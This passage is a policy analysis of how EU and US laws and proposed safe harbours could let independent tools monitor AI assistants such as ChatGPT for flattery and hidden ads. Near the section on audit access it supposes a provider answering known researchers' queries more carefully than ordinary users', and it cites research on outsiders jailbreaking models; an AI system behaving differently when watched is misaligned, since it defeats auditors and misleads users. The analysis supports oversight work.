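The app doesn't need a contract with the bank, so the bank can't make access depend on a fee or on its terms of service. The bank can refuse a registered app only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the regulator. An AI provider, by contrast, can close an account when it decides the user broke its terms.

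Banks complied, but many built poor APIs. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority published an opinion on the obstacles they had created, such as making customers prove their identity more often than necessary. Under the EU's technical rules, if a bank's API left five requests in a row unanswered for 30 seconds each, apps could go back to the web page its customers use, unless a regulator had exempted the bank. This is close to the combination of required and unofficial access that Doctorow wants.

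PSD2 is the best existing model for a user-side monitor, because the customer chooses a tool that works on their behalf. But it covers only payment accounts, and registration would be a heavy burden for a monitor as small as LiveScope.

### The American rule and the dispute over fees

In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives consumers a right to their financial data in electronic form, under rules set by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The CFPB finished those rules only in October 2024. They required banks to share data, including at least 24 months of transactions, free of charge with any app the customer authorised. The largest banks were to start in April 2026.

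Banking groups sued immediately. In 2025 the CFPB, under new leadership, decided to rewrite the rule, and that October a federal judge in Kentucky stopped it from enforcing the old version during the rewrite. JPMorgan Chase had already told data companies that it would charge for access, and Plaid agreed to pay.

The argument has since moved from whether customers may share their data to what sharing should cost, as the title of PYMNTS's *Open Banking Moves From Data Rights to Data Pricing* (2026) suggests. In August 2026 the Trump administration was reviewing the CFPB's new proposal, according to Berry's *What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule* (2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported on 10 August that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees. Four days later, Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite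 new legal battle* (2026) reported that experts expected either the banks or the fintech companies to sue, depending on how the rule treated fees.

Even a small fee for API access could shut out a monitor, though banks can fairly say that a secure API costs money to run and that data companies profit from it. Suppose OpenAI had to give monitors an API and charged one cent for each reply they fetched. A user who received 30 replies a day would cost the monitor's maker about $9 a month in fees alone, so OpenAI could make a free monitor impossible while still obeying the law.

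### What the Digital Services Act gives researchers

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 40 requires those services to give researchers data in two ways.

Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see on the service's pages. Academics and nonprofit researchers both qualify, and they apply directly to the company. The company should supply the data in real time where possible. But the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, found that in the first year companies stalled requests, used inconsistent application forms and supplied poor-quality data.

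Article 40(4) also covers data the public can't see, such as internal documents or the history of what a service recommended. Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025) reported that detailed rules for this route took effect on 29 October 2025. A national regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator, decides whether the researcher qualifies and, if so, sends the company a formal request. For a company with its EU base in Ireland, as most of the largest have, the coordinator is the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

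The conditions rule out most makers of monitors. The European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?* says applicants must belong to a research institution and be independent of commercial interests. They must also study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections, public health or children, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* adds that they must publish their results free of charge.

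### One application, and the record so far

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi describe their team's attempt to get TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application website opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days.

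The application failed on five of seven counts. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) admit in *If at first you don’t succeed* that they had not proved they were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. They also fell short on data security, commercial independence and their justification for the data they requested. They conclude that the procedure resembles a legal case more than a grant application, and that a university's lawyers and security staff should take part from the start. They still accept strict checks because the data can be extremely sensitive.

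Other applicants have done little better. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and six were withdrawn, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Regulators across the EU had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). AlgorithmWatch, whose Instagram project ended under pressure from Facebook, submitted one of the first applications. It wants to know how many people still visit websites after a Google search and how many stop at Google's AI-written summary.

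Regulators had approved no applications by mid-September 2026, according to a keynote by Katrin Weller of the German social science institute GESIS, reported in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also explained that researchers who want to compare several platforms must apply separately for each one.

Researchers could still face delays after approval. According to *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a guide from the Irish law firm Matheson, the company may then challenge the request in court, ask for changes or go to mediation, and the researcher can lose access at any time.

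### What happened when X refused

The Commission has more firmly enforced the duty to share public data. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the DSA. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of that to failures on researcher access. X had read the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, set tight quotas and used its terms of service to forbid researchers from collecting data themselves.

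The decision matters beyond X because it interprets the duty for every large service. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, a platform can't use prices to keep researchers out, reject them because of where they work or ban scraping by contract. The US banking rule may soon lack the protection against prohibitive prices. When Facebook acted against AlgorithmWatch and the Ad Observer team, it relied on the kind of contract ban that the decision rejects.

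The European Commission accepted X's plan to comply, as its *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026) announced on 16 July. X promised free access, faster decisions and new terms without the scraping ban for eligible researchers, and has six months to deliver. The board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that X is also trying to overturn the fine, with the US government's support.

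The duty has applied since 2023, so if X meets its deadline, it will have taken more than three years to comply. Bekavac and Palmieri also point out that lifting a contract ban doesn't create a right to scrape. X could still block a researcher's program by technical means.

### How official data can leave out what matters

Bekavac and Palmieri tested whether the access that companies provide is sufficient. During the 2024 US and 2025 German elections, they ran accounts on Instagram and TikTok and recorded everything the platforms sent to the users' devices. They then requested the same posts through the official research APIs.

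Instagram's API excluded 49.35% of the posts because the accounts behind them had too few followers. TikTok's web page received 186 pieces of information about a post, while its API supplied 32. The missing information included labels showing that the platform had moderated a post or reduced its reach. New material could take up to four days to appear, so posts that vanished after 24 hours never appeared.

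An official API for monitors of AI assistants could have the same weakness. It might provide the text of every reply but omit the model's name or the searches behind the answer. Bekavac and Palmieri found the gaps only because they had also collected data without the platforms' help, as the Ad Observer team did when it checked Facebook's Ad Library.

### ChatGPT becomes a "search engine"

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers questions and can search the web. OpenAI declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The company has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, and Coimisiún na Meán will help the Commission supervise it. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing were in the category before, so Claude and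 the separate Gemini app remain outside it.

It is not settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that the figure of 159.1 million counts users of ChatGPT's search function, while many conversations involve no search. They think ordinary chat could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), which predates the decision, found that the DSA leaves search engines out of its three basic categories of service.

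If chat counts, Article 40(4) could give vetted researchers information that no outside monitor can see, such as hidden instructions or the rule that decides which model answers. It could also settle a question that limits every monitor: how often replies are manipulative. To estimate a share p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, researchers need a random sample of about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

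If the share were about 2% and researchers wanted to estimate it to within half a percentage point, they would need roughly 3,000 replies. ChatGPT produces that many almost instantly, but someone would have to remove personal details from the sample and judge each reply.

Article 40(12) offers less because most ChatGPT answers exist only in private accounts, unlike posts on X, which are on public pages. An academic tester could argue that answers available without logging in are public, and that OpenAI therefore can't use its ban on automated extraction against eligible researchers. No decision has yet addressed this argument.

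OpenAI must also publish a searchable archive of its ads that anyone may use. The archive must show who paid for each ad, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. A record pool could compare the archive with the ads its donors saw.

A monitor's maker can't count on being able to force OpenAI to comply. The Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it was still unclear from the case law in October whether private parties can sue under the DSA (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission can also take years to act. It fined the shopping site Temu in May 2026, two years after designating it.

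### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a separate EU law for "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Its Article 6(9) comes closest to what a user-side monitor needs. It requires gatekeepers to give users, and any outside company a user authorises, free, continuous, real-time access to the data the user provides or generates on the service. A monitor with that right could receive each exchange directly instead of reading it from the page.

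The right doesn't yet apply to ChatGPT because, as PPC Land confirms, the DMA doesn't cover OpenAI. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the law doesn't list generative AI among the services it regulates. It does list search engines, so Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer consider a gatekeeper designation far-fetched. It also lists virtual assistants, which might include ChatGPT when it operates other services for a user.

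Designation could take a while. The DMA presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if, among other things, its service had at least 45 million monthly users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. OpenAI declared about 41 million users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to March 2025. The Commission can designate a company sooner through a market investigation, which it aims to finish within a year. The company then has six months to comply.

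So far, the DMA has treated AI companies mainly as businesses that need access to someone else's data. Google has to share data on searches, rankings and clicks with rival search engines. According to Search Engine Journal, chatbots with search functions can qualify for this data under a binding decision of July 2026 if they meet the DMA's definition of a search engine. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* argued that the draft measures left questions open about chatbots, pricing and audits. The decision doesn't directly help a monitor, because a monitor isn't a search engine and the data concern Google's users in general.

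The DMA's rules on browsers and app stores help monitors only a little. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included Chrome, Safari, Apple's App Store and Google Play, but not Chrome's extension store. Apple and Google must offer developers fair terms in the two app stores, which could help a monitor that Apple rejected because OpenAI's terms didn't permit it. They must also give outside developers the same access to iOS and Android features that their own services have. If Gemini can read an Android screen, a monitor's developer might ask for the same ability, though Google may take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the phone's security.

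### A copy of one's own conversations

People in the EU can also ask for their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whatever the size of the service. Article 15 entitles them to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 20 lets them get the data they provided in a format that software can read and take it to another service. The company normally has one month to respond and can take two more months for complex requests. California gives people similar rights, with a 45-day deadline that a company can extend to 90 days.

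Article 20 clearly covers the user's questions. It is less clear whether it covers the assistant's replies, because regulators interpret "provided" to include data from a person's use of a service but not what the company infers from that data. Article 15 may cover replies that count as the user's personal data. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and an assistant's comments on a user's essay seem very similar. A general list of lawn mowers is less likely to count, and standing instructions that OpenAI gives every user are very unlikely to.

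The major assistants offer exports that include both sides of the conversation, and ChatGPT's file has also included the time of each message and often the model's name. But exports normally leave out temporary chats, and probably hidden instructions too. A company can also refuse to reveal trade secrets, and neither right obliges it to keep information it would otherwise discard.

An export suits a record pool because the donor obtains the file lawfully and can delete private passages before sharing it. It is of little use for warnings, because a user who learns in March that ChatGPT gave bad advice in February may already have followed it.

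### Whether a real-time warning tool qualifies

The table compares the laws for a monitor that warns an ordinary ChatGPT user during a conversation.

| Law | Who can obtain data | What they receive | Speed | Would the monitor qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSD2 (EU) | Registered apps the customer chooses | Payment account data | On request | No, banking only |
| Section 1033 (US) | Apps the customer authorises, under the blocked 2024 rule | Financial data | On request | No, finance only |
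| DSA, Article 40(12) | Eligible researchers, including nonprofits | Public data | Real time where possible | No, research only |
| DSA, Article 40(4) | Vetted researchers | Public and non-public data | Months | No, research only |
| DMA, Article 6(9) | Users and companies they authorise | Data the user provides or generates | Real time | Only if the EU makes OpenAI a gatekeeper for ChatGPT |
| GDPR | The user | Personal data, usually including chats | Up to a month, or three | Too slow |

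Safety Nudges fits these categories awkwardly. Its makers could seek vetted access to study flattery in ChatGPT, because they work at a university and, as Weller noted, applicants don't have to be based in the EU. But they could use the data only for that research, not to power the label that users see under each reply. EverythingThreads, which sells LiveScope, could not apply even for the research, because it has a commercial interest in the result.

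## Proposals to protect user-side monitors

A tool that warns ordinary ChatGPT users has no clear right under existing law to the data it needs. Several proposals would protect such a tool or its makers, but most began as responses to related problems, such as researchers losing their accounts or parents being unable to see who is contacting their children. Each therefore covers only part of what a monitor needs.

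### Two promises from AI companies

A safe harbour is a promise or law that protects people from lawsuits, account bans or both, as long as they meet stated conditions. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise two safe harbours, one from lawsuits and one from account bans, to people who test AI systems in good faith.

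Under the legal safe harbour, a company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive any terms of service that forbid the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it had closed by mistake. Researchers need both because a company can end a project without suing, by closing an account.

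In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed, avoid disrupting them and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. Longpre and colleagues insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge it in their security research policies.

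The technical promise is harder to keep, because a company can't easily tell a researcher's jailbreak from a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggest two approaches. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them access through the institutions' own API keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Meta had already shared social media data in a similar way through the University of Michigan. A company that didn't want to share control could instead publish its criteria, answer applications by a deadline and offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. With advance approval, however, a company could choose a few friendly partners and leave out its critics.

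### What seven companies offered, and what has changed

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several protected people who looked for traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to an account, but generally not those who studied bias, misinformation or ways around a model's safety limits. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed evidence of an appeals process.

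Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist whose tests found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". The researchers withheld most of the other cases to protect the people involved, and they admit that their informal conversations left out anyone who had been too worried to start such research, so their evidence can't show how often suspensions happened.

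OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed stress tests of its API if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

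Progress since then seems slow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) still urged companies and lawmakers to create safe harbours. The main providers' consumer terms still have no general exception for outside research. A company's separate security policy can be more permissive than its terms, as OpenAI's was in 2024, but a developer has to find it, and it may not cover the work.

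Testers would gain most from these promises, since they depend on accounts and do recognisable research. The promises suit readers badly, because someone who wants to know whether ChatGPT is flattering them isn't conducting a study, and a warning is useless if it has to wait 90 days. A safe harbour for readers would have to cover ordinary users and exempt private warnings from any period of confidentiality.

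### How much access each check needs

Goyal, Cen and Ho tried to measure how much outside auditors gain from access to a model's internals, permission to ask more questions, and computing power. They trained auditing programs with different amounts of each and recorded the best performance for every combination. If little access and many questions give the same best performance as more access and fewer questions, an auditor could accept one combination in place of the other.

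The kind of access that mattered most depended on the task. In one test, the auditing program estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups of people, and questions and computing power mattered more than access to the classifiers' internals. In another, the program had to detect when a developer had replaced a model's real response with its response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues found access to the internals decisive for that task. Both tests used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs between questions, computing power and access to internals may not hold for chatbots.

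A tester that checks whether ChatGPT serves speakers of two dialects equally well therefore mainly needs permission to ask a lot of questions. Suppose about half of the answers are good and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size *d* between the groups, with a 5% false alarm rate. For each group it needs roughly

n = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.5, detecting a gap of five percentage points takes 1,568 questions per group, or 3,136 in all. At Wang and colleagues' pace of 150 questions every three hours, that would take about 63 hours, and detecting a gap of one point would take about 65 days. A technical safe harbour that raised the limit on questions would help this tester more than access to the model's internals.

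The result on replaced responses points to a weakness in the same proposal. If universities hand out special keys, the provider knows which questions come from researchers and could answer them more carefully than other users' questions. A tester without access to the internals would struggle to notice this, but could compare its results with chats donated by ordinary users. This is one reason to protect pools of donated chats as well as testers.

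### Sammy's Law

The most developed proposal for real-time access concerns children on social media. Sammy's Law, a bill before Congress, would require large platforms to give outside safety software access. It is named after Sammy Chapman, who was 16 when a drug dealer contacted him through social media and delivered pills containing a fatal dose of fentanyl. Bark, which sells such software, is campaigning for the bill. In *Why Parents Should Know About Sammy’s Law*, a post on Bark's blog, Scovell (2026) complains that many platforms give monitoring tools little or no access. Bark would gain customers from the bill, but its complaint matches the Ad Observer team's experience.

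The text of U.S. Senate's *Sammy's Law* (2026) sets out the following procedure:

1. The toolmaker registers with the FTC and shows how it will protect children's data.
2. A child aged 13 to 16, or the parent of a younger child, gives the tool permission to act on the account.
3. The platform provides a real-time API through which the tool can manage the child's interactions and settings as the child could. The tool can also request copies of the child's data, and the platform may not limit it to less than one transfer an hour.
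4. The tool can alert a parent to listed dangers, such as suicide, eating disorders, fraud and harassment, and should pass on only what a reasonable parent needs to understand the danger.
5. The toolmaker deletes everything else within five days. It may never sell the data, and it pays an independent firm to audit it every year.

A platform that followed the rules in good faith would not be liable for damages over data it had transferred. Facebook justified its action against Ad Observer partly by its privacy obligations, and this immunity would weaken such arguments.

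The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved an amended version of Sammy's Law by 36 votes to 16 on 5 March 2026, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. In June the House passed a larger package on children's online safety by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The text prepared for that vote, the *Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), has no section for Sammy's Law.

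The Senate version of Sammy's Law dates from 20 March, and its sponsors were still pressing for it in July (Knowles, 2026, *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy's Law to give parents new online safety tools*). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists four other children's safety bills that the committee advanced in August. Sammy's Law has support in both parties but has not passed either chamber.

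### Whether it would reach AI chatbots

Sammy's Law would probably not cover ChatGPT, because a private conversation with an assistant involves no other user. The Senate text applies only to services that let children share text, images or video with other users whom they know only through that service. The service must also have more than 100 million monthly users or $1 billion in yearly revenue, which ChatGPT easily exceeds.

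Instagram, however, meets the definition, and the bill covers content "created by or sent to" the child through the account. The bill could therefore cover a teenager's conversation with Meta AI on Instagram, but it would not cover the same conversation in ChatGPT.

Congress is treating chatbots separately. One of the four bills that the Senate committee advanced is the CHATBOT Act, whose sponsors include Senators Cruz and Schatz. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the bill would make AI companies build "family accounts" through which parents control how children use chatbots. The companies would run these controls themselves, so the accounts may help parents but would not help outside monitors.

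Lawmakers could extend Sammy's Law to assistants by replacing its test about other users. They could use the House package's definition of a chatbot, which is a consumer AI system that holds a conversation and generates or selects content in response. They would also have to drop the age limit, since a law for children doesn't help an adult who wants a second opinion on ChatGPT's advice. Finally, they would need to add flattery and hidden advertising to the law's list of dangers.

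Even then, the API might reveal little that isn't already visible. The bill lets a tool manage an account "in the same manner as is available to the child", but gives it no right to see hidden instructions or the rule that selects a model. A platform could also limit data transfers to one an hour, so the user may act on a reply before the tool receives it. The main benefit would be reliable access in phone apps.

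The Senate text would block states from passing their own versions for large social media platforms. California has considered one, *SB1444*, which defines a platform similarly. But a state could apparently still require an API for AI assistants that fall outside that definition.

### Immunity by statute

A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, and the promise doesn't bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy may not cover monitoring for problems such as flattery, which is rarely a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues conclude that lawmakers may have to pass a law to provide protection from criminal liability.

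These proposals build on one that Alex Abdo and colleagues made in 2022 for research on social media. It would protect anyone who follows its rules, whatever their job or employer. This suits monitors better than Europe's rules for researchers because a volunteer developer could qualify without a university post.

Such an immunity should cover contract claims as well as CFAA claims, since hiQ and BrandTotal both lost on contract. It would also have to protect people who supply a tool, because the existing exemptions from section 1201 protect only those who use one.

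A court would decide whether the maker had met the conditions only after the provider sued, and a small maker could run out of money before winning. The immunity would therefore need to let makers have such suits dismissed early and recover their legal costs, as California's anti-SLAPP law does. Without these protections, it might have done little for AlgorithmWatch, which gave up before any lawsuit began.

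### Limits on what a contract can forbid

Immunity from lawsuits doesn't stop a provider from closing a user's account. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to limit providers' terms of service, and they have limited contract terms before. The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that forbid customers to post reviews. The EU's directive on software copyright lets a lawful user of a program observe and test how it works, and no contract can remove that right. The directive might cover the code of ChatGPT's page, which runs in the user's browser, but it is unlikely to cover the model on OpenAI's servers.

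A comparable rule for monitors could bar providers from forbidding or punishing the use of software that reads replies already delivered to the user's own device. Providers could still ban training rival models, sending extra automated requests and breaking security measures. The rule would end the uncertainty over whether such software breaks OpenAI's ban on "programmatic" extraction. It would not protect testers, whose questions cost the provider money.

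Providers could object that such a rule forces them to tolerate spyware such as Urban VPN Proxy. To avoid this, the rule could protect only tools that meet basic privacy conditions, the simplest being that no chat text leaves the device.

Enforcement would be harder, because a provider could suspend a monitor's users and cite another reason, or none. The rule would therefore have to require providers to explain each suspension, and someone outside the company would have to review the explanation if the user had been running a monitor.

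### Duties on extension stores

When Google removes an extension from Chrome's store, the developer needs to know why and be able to contest the decision. The DSA already requires online platforms to give reasons for removing content and to accept complaints free of charge for at least six months afterward. It also lets people take a dispute to an outside body, though that body's decision doesn't bind the platform. These duties appear to cover extension stores, since the stores publish developers' work.

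However, the platform may give its reasons at the moment of removal, so a monitor can lose its distribution before its maker can reply. Sammy's Law has a better model for the toolmakers it covers. The FTC would have to let them appeal a penalty, and would usually give them 45 days to correct a problem found in an audit. It could still suspend a tool during the appeal if the public faced a continuing serious risk.

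Stores would need that exception too. A rule that kept every extension available for 45 days would have given Urban VPN Proxy another six weeks to copy conversations. But when Google removes a monitor that covers Gemini, it shouldn't be the only judge of whether the danger is real. An outside reviewer with the power to restore the extension would matter more than another way to appeal to Google.

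### Accrediting monitors

Under accreditation, a body inspects a monitor and certifies that it meets a standard. Longpre and colleagues propose that trusted universities do this for researchers, and Sammy's Law would give that role to the FTC. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for firms that audit AI companies, with several tiers and endorsements for particular skills. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to revoke a firm's accreditation.

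Inspection would clearly benefit privacy, because an inspector could check whether a remote reader's maker deletes chats on time and sells no data. Inspections would have to continue after certification, because updates change the extensions. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about audits of AI systems, whose findings can become misleading within days or weeks.

The cost of registration and yearly audits could shut out small makers. *Sammy's Law* (Gardner and Inserra, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says these would be "tremendously expensive" for newcomers but gives no figure. If a yearly audit cost £25,000, for example, a local reader that already cost £80,000 a year would need 876 subscribers at £9.99 a month instead of 668, or 1.05 million users instead of 800,000 if it relied on donations. The Senate bill also defines a toolmaker as someone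 who acts "for commercial purposes", which might exclude a volunteer project.

Tiered requirements could reduce this problem. A local reader that sends no chat text could publish its code and invite anyone to test its traffic, without needing a certificate. A remote reader could face stricter inspection as its number of users grew. Only tools that received private data through a compulsory API would need the full audit.

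### Attackers, copied models and favourites

Opponents of safe harbours worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection depends on what people did, which a court can examine afterwards, so attackers would gain nothing by calling themselves researchers. This argument is convincing for lawsuits but weaker for account bans, because a company that waits for an investigation before banning an account may let an attack continue. Approving researchers in advance reduces that risk but excludes unknown researchers. Monitors that only read the assistant's responses don't need this compromise, because they never have to trick the model.

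Companies also fear that outsiders will copy their models. Goyal and colleagues accept that even ordinary API access can help someone distil a model, meaning train a cheaper one on its answers. A tester's few thousand questions would be of limited use for this, but a remote reader with 100,000 users who each receive 30 replies a day would collect 3 million replies daily on its server. Reasonable conditions for remote readers would be a ban on training with the replies and a short deadline for deleting them. Local readers would not need these conditions because they collect nothing that anyone could use.

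The strongest objection to compulsory APIs is that they could expose private messages. Gardner and Inserra note that a tool on one child's account also receives what other children wrote, and that a 2023 attack on an API at the phone company T-Mobile exposed 37 million accounts. They also fear that officials could use safety software to get encrypted messages with a subpoena no judge had approved. The Senate text generally requires a judge or grand jury for government requests, but it also permits any disclosure that another law requires. Chats with an assistant involve fewer third parties, but a central store of these chats would be at least as attractive to thieves.

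Gardner and Inserra's last concern is that the FTC could favour toolmakers who monitor some opinions and ignore others. A monitor that judged political bias in ChatGPT's answers would be especially exposed to such pressure. But leaving the choice to companies doesn't avoid favouritism. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that knowing people at OpenAI seemed to improve their chances of getting access. Rules that protect any tool with certain properties allow less favouritism than a list of approved makers, whoever keeps the list.

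### The proposals against the five conditions

The table shows each proposal's likely effect on an independent monitor if companies or lawmakers adopted it as described above. "None" means no direct effect.

| Proposal | Sight | Distribution | Legal safety | Funding | Users' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary legal safe harbour | None | None | Some, while the company keeps its promise | None | None |
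| Technical safe harbour | Large for testers, none for readers | None | Some, against account bans | Small, if it includes free API credits | None |
| Sammy's Law, extended to assistants and adults | Large for chat text, little for hidden data | Large, because it reaches phone apps | Large for registered tools | Harmful, because of audit costs | Large |
| Statutory immunity | None | None | Large in court, none against account bans | Small, if the losing company pays legal costs | None |
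| Limits on contract terms | None | Small, because users need not fear a ban | Large for readers | None | Some, if privacy is a condition |
| Duties on extension stores | None | Large | None | None | Harmful if unsafe tools stay up during appeals |
| Accreditation | None, unless it unlocks an API | Some, if stores recognise it | Some, if immunity depends on it | Harmful to small makers | Large |

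None of the proposals pays for a developer. Those that do most for users' trust also cost the maker most.

### A minimal combination for a local reader

Consider a free extension that looks for flattery in ChatGPT's replies. It analyses the visible text on the user's device and shows its warnings in the browser's side panel. It sends no chat text anywhere, so it can do without accreditation, and it needs no API on a computer. Three protections would cover most of its legal and commercial risks:

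1. A limit on contract terms, so that OpenAI can't ban people for using the extension.
2. A statutory immunity for its maker, with early dismissal of weak claims and payment of legal costs.
3. A duty on extension stores to give notice, reasons and an appeal to someone outside the company.

| Means of resistance | What remains possible |
|---|---|
| Suing the maker | Little, if the extension meets the conditions |
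| Suspending users | Suspension for some other stated reason |
| Closing the maker's own account | Possible unless the contract rule also covers developers |
| Removing the extension from the store | Removal after notice, or at once for a serious danger |
| Redesigning the page | Fully open |
| Detecting the extension and refusing to load | Fully open |
| Scrambling the text | Fully open |
| Moving users to an app or a privileged browser panel | Fully open |

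Redesigns are a matter of speed. If the page changes *k* times a year in ways that break the extension, its maker needs *r* days to repair it and the store takes *s* days to publish the repair, the extension is broken for a share of the year equal to

k(r + s) / 365

With twelve such redesigns, and one day for each repair plus three for the store's review, that share is 13%. Chrome's rules forbid extensions from running code downloaded from elsewhere but allow them to download data. If each repair only changes a list of where messages appear on the page, users can receive it the same day, and the share falls to about 3%. A deadline for reviewing urgent updates would help with larger repairs and might be more useful to this extension than the right of appeal.

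Detection and scrambling are harder to address. Section 1201 could apply if the extension disguised itself or unscrambled the text. If an immunity excluded tools that bypass barriers, OpenAI could make a lawful extension unlawful by adding a barrier. Lawmakers could forbid barriers aimed at monitors, but OpenAI could say it was stopping spyware or bulk copying, and a court would have to determine its motive. Scrambling also has a drawback for the provider, because it can break the screen readers that blind people use.

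The combination does not help people who use ChatGPT's app. An extended version of Sammy's Law could cover them, but the toolmaker would have to register, pay for audits and receive private chats on a server, all of which the local design avoided.
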